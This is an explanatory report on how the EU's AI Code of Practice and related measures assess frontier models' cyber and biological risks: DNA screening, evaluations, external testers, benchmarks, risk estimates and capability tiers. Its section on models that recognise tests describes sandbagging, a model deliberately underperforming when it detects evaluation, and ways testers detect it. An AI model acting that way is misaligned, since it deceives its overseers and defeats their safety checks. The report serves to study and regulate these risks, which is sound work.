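An API lets the developer watch for unusual requests, keep its safeguards in place and withdraw access. Someone who has the full model can remove the safeguards and pass the model on, and the developer cannot recall it. However, an API can also widen access, because users do not need powerful computers or much technical skill.

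Some companies already work this way. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through an API, but gives the parameters only to non-commercial users, such as academics. But for most developers, managed access is voluntary and costs money. It can also be unfair, since checks on whether users are legitimate tend to favour well-known institutions over new or poor ones, particularly those in the Global South. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders pay for shared platforms that could run the checks for many developers.

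### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A design on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into physical material, which researchers usually do by ordering custom-made DNA or RNA from a commercial supplier. The supplier can check whether the sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to order it. These checks work the same way whether the customer used ESM3, a chat model or a textbook, so nobody has to decide which models are general-purpose.

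RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) confirms that no law requires this screening across the European Economic Area. Some suppliers screen anyway, but they pay for checks that benefit everyone, and customers who dislike the checks can buy elsewhere.

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a proposal from 16 December 2025, would make checks compulsory. It covers a list of "biotechnology products of concern", which includes synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens. Under the proposal:

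- Suppliers would verify each customer's identity, affiliation and intended use, and assess whether the need is legitimate. They could rely on an equivalent check from the past five years if the new order is similar.
- They would refuse suspicious orders, report them to a national contact point within 24 hours, and keep records for three years.
- Benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, would need a built-in mechanism to screen for sequences of concern.
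- National authorities would inspect suppliers, could make test purchases, and could impose fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual turnover.

Under the proposal, an advisory group of up to 25 experts would monitor biological AI models and alert the Commission and member states if a model "not covered by" the AI Act seemed to pose a biological systemic risk. This wording suggests that the Commission expects some dangerous models to fall outside the Act. After an alert, the Commission and member states would have to take "appropriate measures", but the articles that set this out do not require the model's developer to assess or reduce the risk. The clause on measures refers to the wrong paragraph, one about dialogue between experts, but legislators will presumably correct this.

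RAND Europe estimates that compulsory screening would bring average net benefits of about €4.6 billion a year over ten years, compared with €1.1 billion if only EU-funded researchers had to use suppliers that screen, and €193 million for voluntary guidance. The costs are relatively easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how often rare disasters would otherwise happen, which nobody knows well. The ranking of the three options is therefore more reliable than the amounts. Sentinel Bio, which supported the study, also funded NTI's work on managed access.

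Screening has weaknesses even when it is compulsory. A determined buyer can try suppliers outside the EU. A new US policy covers only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that stricter American rules on market access could spread screening worldwide, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Screening may also miss AI-designed sequences, which can look unlike anything on a list of known dangers. Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, put some data and tools from a study of this weakness under tiered access because others could have used them to get past the checks.

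The Biotech Act has moved slowly, perhaps because biosecurity is a small part of it. *European biotech act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), describes the act's main aim as making the EU's health biotechnology industry more competitive. Members of the Parliament have tabled hundreds of amendments, and numbers 603 to 857 appear in *Amendments 603*, from the Publications Office of the EU. The agreement governments reached in June, reported in Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), covered a companion law on modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, not the proposal itself. According to an agenda from the Council of the EU (2026), national officials planned to spend their meeting of 9 and 10 July on the proposal's rules for clinical trials.

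## How are models tested for dangerous abilities before release?

A signatory of the Code must justify to the AI Office why its model's risks are acceptable, which requires evidence of what the model can do. Much of this evidence comes from model evaluations. Measure 3.2 requires the signatory to run them for each systemic risk it has identified, and Appendix 3 sets the standard they must meet. For cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, the evaluations mainly test what the model could do for an attacker if no safeguards blocked it.

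Signatories to the Code choose their own tests, but Samwald and colleagues require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". They list question sets, practical tasks, adversarial testing and studies with human participants as examples. Their glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so a signatory cannot simply copy its competitors' tests. Some of the testing must also be open-ended, because a fixed list of questions cannot reveal an ability nobody thought to ask about.

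### What counts as a good test

Appendix 3 requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate for the setting where the test was run. This requires a large enough sample, repeated runs, and questions that the model did not see in training. External validity means that the results are a fair guide to what the model would do elsewhere.

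A setup error in Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which was a flaw in the test's internal validity. The lack of a security team limited the test's external validity. Under the Code, a signatory can partly address the second problem by documenting how the test differs from the real world.

Reproducibility means that other researchers can repeat a test and get consistent results. This is difficult for tests of dangerous abilities, because publishing a test of biological knowledge might help people who want to cause harm, and the questions may end up in the training data of later models. The Code therefore lets signatories demonstrate reproducibility by sharing their data and methods securely with the AI Office.

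Elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's full ability, is probably the requirement that affects results most. Testers can give the model more computing time, better instructions or extra tools, or train it further. At a minimum, they have to match what attackers in the relevant risk scenario could achieve and how customers are likely to use the model. If the scenario involves an intelligence service that would spend weeks building software around the model, typing in a few questions is not an adequate test. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, for example, a limit on the amount of text made the best models look considerably weaker than they were.

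A weakness of this rule is that signatories write their own risk scenarios, so a company whose scenarios include only unskilled attackers has much less elicitation to do.

Testers also need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse requests. Otherwise they could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The Code also calls for enough staff and computing power to check the results for software bugs and stray refusals. The team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, which members can show through, for example, a doctorate, a published test or three years of relevant work.

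The Code's guidance is to allow at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse most evaluations. This is not a fixed minimum, and some methods take far longer. In the 2025 trial with biology novices, the laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, or 40 business days. Anthropic reported on four successive Mythos models between April and November 2026, so a trial of that length could easily be out of date by the time anyone had analysed the results.

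### Outside evaluators

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result. The Code therefore requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model as well, with access, time and resources comparable to those of the company's own team. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and secure computer systems, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder for it to learn the questions and prepare its next model for them.

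Independence is difficult to define in practice. The Code rules out financial dependence on the signatory, but evaluators need funding, and a small organisation that gets most of its income from a few AI companies may hesitate to displease them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on the subject.

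A signatory can go without external evaluators in two situations. One is when it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any. It must then account for the missing evidence when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could also cause its own search to fail by offering poor terms.

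The other is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. Suppose a company released a large model in spring after a full assessment and wants to release a smaller, cheaper version in autumn. The spring model can serve as the "safe reference model" if the AI Office has received its Model Report and there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The autumn model then qualifies for lighter treatment if

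- the company foresees no materially different risk scenario for it;
- it scores no higher than the spring model on short, state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from negligible differences; and
- the company knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so the autumn model might qualify for CBRN but not for cyber offence. If it qualifies, the company can skip the external evaluation before release and does not have to give outside researchers the special access that the Code otherwise requires afterwards. If the spring model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped.

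This saves much repeated work, but short benchmarks are a weak basis for comparing models. Two models with nearly identical scores on short questions could differ greatly in an attack that takes hours, and the last condition covers only differences the company knows about. A model can also serve as a reference without having been assessed under the Code if it reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. This loophole matters less over time because a frontier model from late 2026 would not count as similar to one from early 2025.

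### What the main methods can show

The cheapest method is to give the model a set of questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, contains questions about how to solve the kinds of laboratory problems that practising virologists face. A developer can run such a test on every version of a model within hours.

In cybersecurity, testers can have the model attempt an attack itself. In a "capture the flag" task, they hide a piece of text on a computer, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A program can score the attempt. Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's procurement site, lists a £545,000 contract for designing and building such tasks, each testing one ability that a model would need for an attack.

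| Method | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Questions about failed virology experiments | Whether the model has specialist knowledge | Whether a person could act on the answers |
| Practical task | Retrieving hidden text from one computer | Whether the model can carry out a single step | Whether it can combine many steps |
| Simulated network | A 32-step attack on an imitation company | Whether it can plan and complete a long attack | Whether real defenders would stop it |
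| Expert red-teaming | Specialists spend days trying to get harmful help | Unexpected abilities, and errors that only an expert would notice | How typical the findings are, since they depend on who is testing |
| Human uplift study | Novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model | Whether people do better with the model | Small or rare effects, unless the study is very large |

The best method depends on the risk. Testing a model on a simulated network measures the danger of cyberattacks fairly directly, but for biological work only an uplift study measures what a person can achieve with the model's help. Uplift studies are slow, however, and each one covers only the models and the kind of people it tested.

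Question sets are more useful for ruling out a risk than for proving one. If a model without safeguards cannot answer basic questions about viruses, even after testers have tried hard to draw out the answers, it is unlikely to guide a novice through the laboratory. A high score is much weaker evidence that it could, as the 2025 trial with novices showed. The best models now score well on most of the cheap tests, so their developers have to rely on the expensive ones for useful evidence.

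### How far public benchmarks cover the Code's risks

When AI companies announce a model, they usually publish its scores on well-known benchmarks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how much those benchmarks test the capabilities and behavioural tendencies listed in the Code's appendix. They reviewed the documentation of five large developers and selected six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Five were in common use, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard questions. The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by the capability or tendency they tested, after checking this method against 597 questions that human experts had labelled.

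On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are insufficient evidence of compliance.

That conclusion is right for the six benchmarks, but the choice of benchmarks explains much of the result. All six are question sets, and 59% of the questions come from MMLU, a broad test of 57 subjects. The study left out coding tests. It also left out SecureBio's biological test, although its review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The findings therefore show that the scores in a typical product announcement provide very little information about systemic risk, but they don't establish that the leading companies fail to test for biological or cyber misuse.

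*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, hosted by EuroSafeAI. The index sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks about harmful behaviour under the Code's four specified risks. The researchers tested 18 models on these items, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

The researchers first give each model a test item in its published form. They do not count this result towards the score, because the model may have seen the item in training. They then repeat the request with different wording, tone or framing, or ask the model to reconsider. Finally, they place the request inside a longer, simulated job, with invented documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish the task. These changes bring the test closer to real misuse, since an attacker whose request fails will usually rephrase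 it or disguise it as ordinary work.

The index can show either a model's average score or a worst-case score, which counts only the lowest result for each item. **Worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than average scores.** Some of this drop occurs because the lowest of several results can never be above their average. But the worst case is more relevant to misuse, because an attacker can try many versions and needs only one to work. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of the altered items still tested the original harm, so roughly one in six may have tested something else.

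The index mainly measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests, whereas most of the tests under Appendix 3 measure how much help it could give. In the published overview, Anthropic's models score 85.7 out of 100 for CBRN and Mistral's score 9.4. This suggests that Mistral's models comply with far more harmful requests, but not that they can give more help with weapons. A capable model may be more dangerous than a weak one that always complies, even if the capable model usually refuses.

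Users of the dashboard can take this into account by choosing how much weight (*w*, from 0 to 1) to give to capability. The index combines the safety score *s* with a measure of general capability *c* as follows:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

In an invented example, a capable model has a safety score *s* of 80 and a capability score *c* of 70, while a weaker model has *s* = 40 and *c* = 30. If capability has no weight, the capable model scores 80 and the weaker one 40. If capability and safety have equal weight, they score about 49 and 53, so the weaker model scores higher. No formula can determine which weight is right. General capability is also a rough substitute for the abilities that matter, since a model could be good at law and mediocre at virology.

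The dashboard's readers may miss such limits. In a survey of 21 people who tried it, 20 said they understood what the score means, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

### Comparing results between providers

The AI Office will mostly see providers' own evaluations, and GovAI found that those for biological risk are hard to compare. The choice of baseline can greatly change the apparent result. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a task with no help, 20% with the internet, and 30% with the internet and a model. Companies could correctly report that the model makes novices six times as likely to succeed as with no help, 1.5 times as likely as with the internet alone, or ten percentage points more likely than with the internet alone.

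Real evaluations differ even more than this, and nobody can convert their results from one measure to another. The 2025 trial measured success rates, Anthropic counted critical failures, and experts rated how much a model helped.

For each relevant evaluation, the Code requires signatories to explain in the Model Report how they ran and scored the test and elicited the model's abilities, and to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. They should report scores next to human baselines "where applicable". But the Code does not specify a baseline or a common layout, so the AI Office could receive thorough reports that it cannot compare.

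In October 2026, GovAI made nine recommendations for managing biological risk, and one of its five priorities was that providers report uplift in a standardised format. To make the three invented companies' figures comparable, each report would need to include both groups' success rates and the ratio between them, along with who took part, which tools each group had, whether the safeguards were on, and how uncertain the result is. Companies could still use different tests, which is an advantage because a single official test would encourage them to train their models for it, and it would stop being useful once every model passed.

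GovAI also noted that evaluations have concentrated on the public version of a model. Evaluators have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give vetted users abilities withheld from the public. If a company switches off its biology filters for approved researchers, tests of the public version reveal little about the harm that a malicious researcher, or someone who has stolen a researcher's password, could do. GovAI wants providers to evaluate these programmes too. Some of its recommendations would require the AI Office to issue guidance or revise the Code.

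### The tests the AI Office has commissioned

The AI Office is also buying its own tests so that it does not have to rely entirely on the companies. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six contracts. Five cover CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth is for software to test models that act as agents. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* puts the total budget at €9.08 million. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists €1.8 million for the CBRN contract and €2 million for the cyber offence contract.

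For each of the five risks, the contractor develops risk scenarios and thresholds with the AI Office, adapts existing public tests, and builds new tests private to the Commission. Companies cannot train on the private questions, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of public benchmarks. The contractors also provide red-teaming and uplift studies on request.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN contract. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists SecureBio and the risk-modelling organisation SaferAI as partners. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors, and the work will take three years. SecureBio is responsible for the biological tests. It will supply the Virology Capabilities Test, write new tests for threats that existing ones miss, and measure how well human experts do on them (SecureBio,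 2026).

A group led by Capgemini, a French technology and consulting company, has most likely won the tender's cyber offence contract. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reported Capgemini's role on 10 November, nine months after FAR.AI announced the CBRN contract. The subject of the reported work fits the cyber offence contract, but the link is an inference. Woollacott adds that the programme could lead to mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU. At present, providers carry out or arrange the tests themselves. Another consultancy, Technopolis Group, which earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code, is working on the sociotechnical risks.

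The contracts may also make test results easier to compare. Each of the five risk contractors must create a reference procedure and a reporting template, and FAR.AI intends to shape standardised reporting for CBRN risks. GovAI, a subcontractor, is well placed to promote the format it recommends. If the AI Office asked signatories to use the same template, it could compare their results with one another and with its own.

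The CBRN contract is worth about €600,000 a year. That money also has to pay for workshops, new tests and regular briefings, so it is unlikely to fund many laboratory trials with 150 participants. In July 2026, the European Commission announced that it would launch a call to establish a further EU evaluation capacity, which will cover cybersecurity and should be operational in 2027.

### How much testing is proportionate?

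*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a paper in the repository of the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes the general difficulty of regulating AI in a way that manages risk effectively without compromising innovation. Testing costs money and delays useful products. It also takes up specialists' time, and few people understand both virology and language models.

Under the Code, the level of scrutiny should match the risk. Signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods, but they can use a simpler method if it can "conclusively" rule the risk out. They do not have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The lighter tests they run during development are exempt from Appendix 3, and smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help. The Code also endorses sharing methods and infrastructure, so that each company would not have to build its own simulated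 network.

A sensible signatory would start with cheap tests and move to more expensive ones only if it could not rule out a serious risk. A model that failed basic cyber tasks, even after testers had worked well to draw out its abilities, would not need weeks of testing on a simulated power station. This approach puts most of the cost on the companies with the most capable models, and those companies can usually afford it.

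The arrangement helps small companies behind the frontier less than large ones. A large company can compare a new model with one of its own. A small company's model may be much weaker than a competitor's that has passed every test, but the small company normally cannot use the competitor's model as a safe reference, because it would need that model's parameters and all the other information required for a full assessment. If the AI Office held comparable results for many models, it could perhaps offer small providers a reference point, but the Code does not give it that role.

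The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. For biological weapons, this weighs against cutting back on testing, since the rare outcomes that matter most are the hardest to test for. Proportionality can justify skipping a test whose result is obvious in advance, but it is a poor reason to skip a test that is merely slow.

### Models that recognise tests

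These methods work only if the model performs as well as it can, but a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code classes sandbagging as deception and requires signatories to minimise the risk of it during evaluations. It also lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk.

The main misuse concern is that a model performs poorly for testers but well for an attacker. A model might also perform poorly whenever a request looks harmful, whoever makes it. This would resemble a refusal, but the model would still have the ability, and an attacker who obtained its parameters might be able to bring it out with further training. A signatory should therefore treat the model as having the hidden ability in both cases.

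Testers have several ways to look for sandbagging:

- They can read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, for signs that it has noticed the test. The Code provides for access to this text and, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity.
- They can train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then rises far more than so little training could explain, it probably had the ability already.
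- They can compare its results on a dangerous task and a harmless one of the same difficulty.
- They can make the test look like ordinary use, much as Emmerson and colleagues did with invented documents and conversations.

None of these is conclusive. A model does not necessarily write down everything that influences its behaviour, and two tasks are seldom equally difficult. Realistic tests are also hard to build for cyberattacks, because testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital, and an imitation may lack the clutter that builds up as real staff use a system for years.

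Sandbagging undermines the main advantage of inexpensive tests, which is that a low score can rule out a risk. High scores on practical tasks are more trustworthy, since a model cannot complete a 32-step attack without the ability to do so. A signatory that bases a release on low scores should therefore explain in its Model Report how it checked for sandbagging.

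## How is the risk estimated, and who decides whether it is acceptable?

Before releasing a model, signatories of the Code have to estimate how much harm its misuse would cause, which test results alone do not show. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated company in Zero Energy on every attempt, but nobody can tell from that how many real companies criminals would attack with its help, or how much damage they would do. Signatories therefore describe how an attack could happen, estimate its probability and severity, and compare the result with limits they have set themselves. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

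### From a scenario to an estimate

The process starts with risk scenarios, each describing a course of events through which the model could contribute to harm. Measure 2.2 of the Code leaves their number and level of detail largely to the signatory. A scenario such as "criminals use the model against hospitals" is too vague to estimate. A more specific scenario is that a small, experienced gang uses the model to break into medium-sized hospitals and demands a ransom for their data. Assessors can then ask how many such gangs exist and how often they succeed.

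Nobody can model every possible attack. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post on modelling cyber risk, suggests sorting attacks by attacker, target and method, then modelling the combinations that could do the most harm. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to state their assumptions, including the tools, skills and resources an attacker would need. A reader who disagrees with the estimate can then see which assumption to challenge.

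The signatory also gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident records, forecasts and interviews with experts (Measure 3.1). It then models the risk by tracing the steps from the model's abilities to the harm (Measure 3.3), and estimates the harm's probability and severity (Measure 3.4). According to Samwald and colleagues, the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages and euros.

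*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises the lack of guidance on presenting such estimates without hiding the uncertainty. Describing risk in words is especially risky because two executives may agree that an attack is "unlikely" when one means a 1 in 10 chance and the other means 1 in 1,000. Numbers can seem more precise than they are, but they at least make this kind of disagreement visible.

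### A worked example

The simplest quantitative model of a cyberattack multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of groups × attacks per group per year × chance of success × damage per success

All the figures in this example are invented. They describe one scenario, with and without help from a new AI model that has no safeguards.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
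| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attacks per group per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | €50 million | €50 million |
| Successful attacks per year | 2 | 7.2 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **€100 million** | **€360 million** |

The expected loss is 3.6 times as high, although none of the factors doubled. The model's contribution is the increase of €260 million.

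Suppose the provider has decided to accept at most €100 million of added loss a year. It can then release the model only if its safeguards remove about 62% or more of the increase. Removing 80% would leave €52 million, while removing 50% would leave €130 million, which is over the limit.

The Code requires a safety margin for this reason. Suppose a provider's tests suggest its safeguards remove 80% of the added loss, but attackers often get round safeguards in ways that testers missed. The provider would release the model if it assumed 80%, but not if it allowed for a fall to 50%.

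The other inputs are uncertain too. If the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability and attackers would succeed 12% of the time, the increase would be €440 million, and the safeguards would have to remove 77% of it. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four factors is 50% too high, the estimated loss is about five times the true loss.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most detailed public attempt at this kind of calculation comes from SaferAI, one of the partners in the AI Office's CBRN contract. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They worked in six steps:

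1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider range of attacks.
2. Build a model of each one from the same four factors as in the example above.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past cases, threat intelligence and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. They used two public sets of cybersecurity tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task.
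6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges many times, which yields a range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

They split an attack into stages and multiplied the probabilities of success at each stage. For example, an attack with four stages might have a 50% chance of getting through each of the first three and a 40% chance of getting through the last, which makes 5% overall. If AI raised only the last figure to 64%, the overall chance would be 8%, as in the invented example. This approach can show which stage is the bottleneck, and so where a safeguard or a better defence would help most.

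The fifth step relies on judgement because there is little historical data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. For that study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them.

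The AI models of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing. Estimated losses were higher still for a future AI model that could solve all the tasks. AI brought in more attackers in some scenarios and made attacks more successful or more damaging in others, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of the increase.

These results are less reliable than the method suggests. The nine experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the rest, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the values. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two methods, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers,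 were up to 70% lower, and the two methods' estimates of the rise in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The two exceptions, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large companies, also look doubtful. Claude reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the rare, very large losses and so lowered the average. The state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in September 2025 evidently found it worth using, even though it had to check the results.

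Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that experts could pinpoint their disagreements. The figures for "current" AI are also out of date, since the team assumed a model that could complete 55% of the tasks in Cybench.

A second estimate covers computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, July 2026) estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write exploits as good as those of the best attackers, worms that destroy data would plausibly cause billions of dollars in added damage a year. In a pilot survey of experts and skilled forecasters, the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed this ability was widely available.

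Even current losses from cybercrime, the starting point for the estimate, are uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts them at about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. An AI model that increased losses by 1% would add $5 billion a year using the first figure and $166 million using the second. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound, which seems right, since many victims never report their losses. But a company that wanted a small estimate could still cite the FBI figure.

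### Why biological estimates are more fragile

A provider could use the same formula for biological weapons, but it would have far less evidence for the inputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the toll rises to a hundred deaths a year, and if it is 1 in a million, the toll falls to one.

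No test measures that probability. Evaluations and uplift studies cannot show how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they could get the materials, or whether the disease would spread. Researchers can measure one factor, the effect of AI on success, but even that is very uncertain. In the 2025 trial with biology novices, the highest plausible effect was about eleven times the lowest.

Experience would not correct the estimate of epidemic risk soon enough either. In the cyber example, successful attacks rise from two a year to about seven, so a badly wrong estimate should become obvious within a year or two. But the chance of 50 years passing without an epidemic is 99.5% if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and 99.95% if it is 1 in 100,000, so 50 years without one would be almost no help in deciding which estimate was right.

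The average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A risk that causes no deaths in nearly every year but, very rarely, kills a million people could average ten deaths a year, which may sound tolerable compared with road accidents. A provider could instead set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, but it would still have to estimate that probability.

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical limit for biological risk and concluded that there was too little evidence. Evidence is also scarce for the most extreme cyberattacks. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to be catastrophic, about ten thousand times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The frequency of past small attacks is little help in estimating the chance of one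 that large.

### Risk tiers

Providers mostly avoid these calculations by basing decisions on what a model can do. They define risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk that require particular safeguards. Measure 4.1 of the Code makes tiers compulsory for cyber offence and CBRN. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, which should give the AI Office some warning.

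OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework that OpenAI uses to comply with the Code. It has three tiers for each of these two risks. The lowest covers models that add little to public sources or mainly help with known methods, so the table shows only the upper two.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based on the Code and written for a hypothetical developer. In a later version, METR warned that it did not consider the example to be state of the art or sufficient to make risks acceptable. The example is still a useful comparison because its tiers are more specific than most companies'.

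| Framework | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production cycle without human help |
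| Anthropic | No tier in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic training make and use a catastrophic weapon. CB-2: can replace the rare experts needed for a new one |
| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" (version 3.0, September 2025) | A threshold that METR treats as equivalent to the one in its example |
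| METR's example (no real provider) | Solves, half the time, tasks that take a typical expert eight hours, at no more than the cost of human experts | Gives non-experts guidance that makes them much more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people |

The biological tiers are fairly similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both separate help for people with basic training from help that leads to new weapons, and METR suggests that companies past the first level add a second for experts. For Tier 2, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a model can't drop out of the tier merely because competitors now offer the same help. Under the Act's specificity test, by contrast, a risk can stop being systemic as older models catch up.

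The cyber tiers differ much more. OpenAI bases its tiers on what the model can do, while Google bases its tiers on the harm that would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's middle level without reaching Google's threshold. Google's approach is closer to what the public cares about, but someone has to estimate the expected harm to tell whether a model has reached its threshold.

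METR's cyber tier is the easiest to measure. Claude Mythos Preview had probably passed that tier's capability test by spring 2026, judging by its perfect score on the AI Security Institute's longest tasks. OpenAI's Tier 2 is more open to dispute because it requires deciding whether a target is "reasonably" well protected.

According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's earlier policy described a possible cyber threshold but left it undecided, and version 3.0 dropped it. Anthropic continued to test its models for cyber abilities. A company may use one document for its own policy and another for the Code, as OpenAI does, so the missing threshold does not necessarily breach the Code. But as a signatory, Anthropic needs a cyber tier in the Framework it gives the AI Office.

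Tiers are easier to use than estimates of harm, but they leave out much of what determines the risk. Murray and colleagues object that a company that measures only capabilities cannot know how far its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. In the worked example, the model would have reached Tier 2 whether the remaining loss was €52 million or €130 million. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of cyber and CBRN harm. Its public framework contains no such probabilities, but it does give a measure of severity, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses.

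### The safety margin and the duty not to proceed

A signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable by applying its tiers with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that attackers bypass or switch off. The Code does not specify the margin's size. In the worked example, a provider could lower its limit from €100 million to €50 million. A provider using tiers can treat a model as having reached the next tier before the evidence is conclusive.

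METR notes that in 2025 the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all decided that their models might have reached the relevant threshold for biological risk, and added safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its older Preparedness Framework. The definition of this level is almost identical to that of Tier 3. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had enough evidence to confirm the level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

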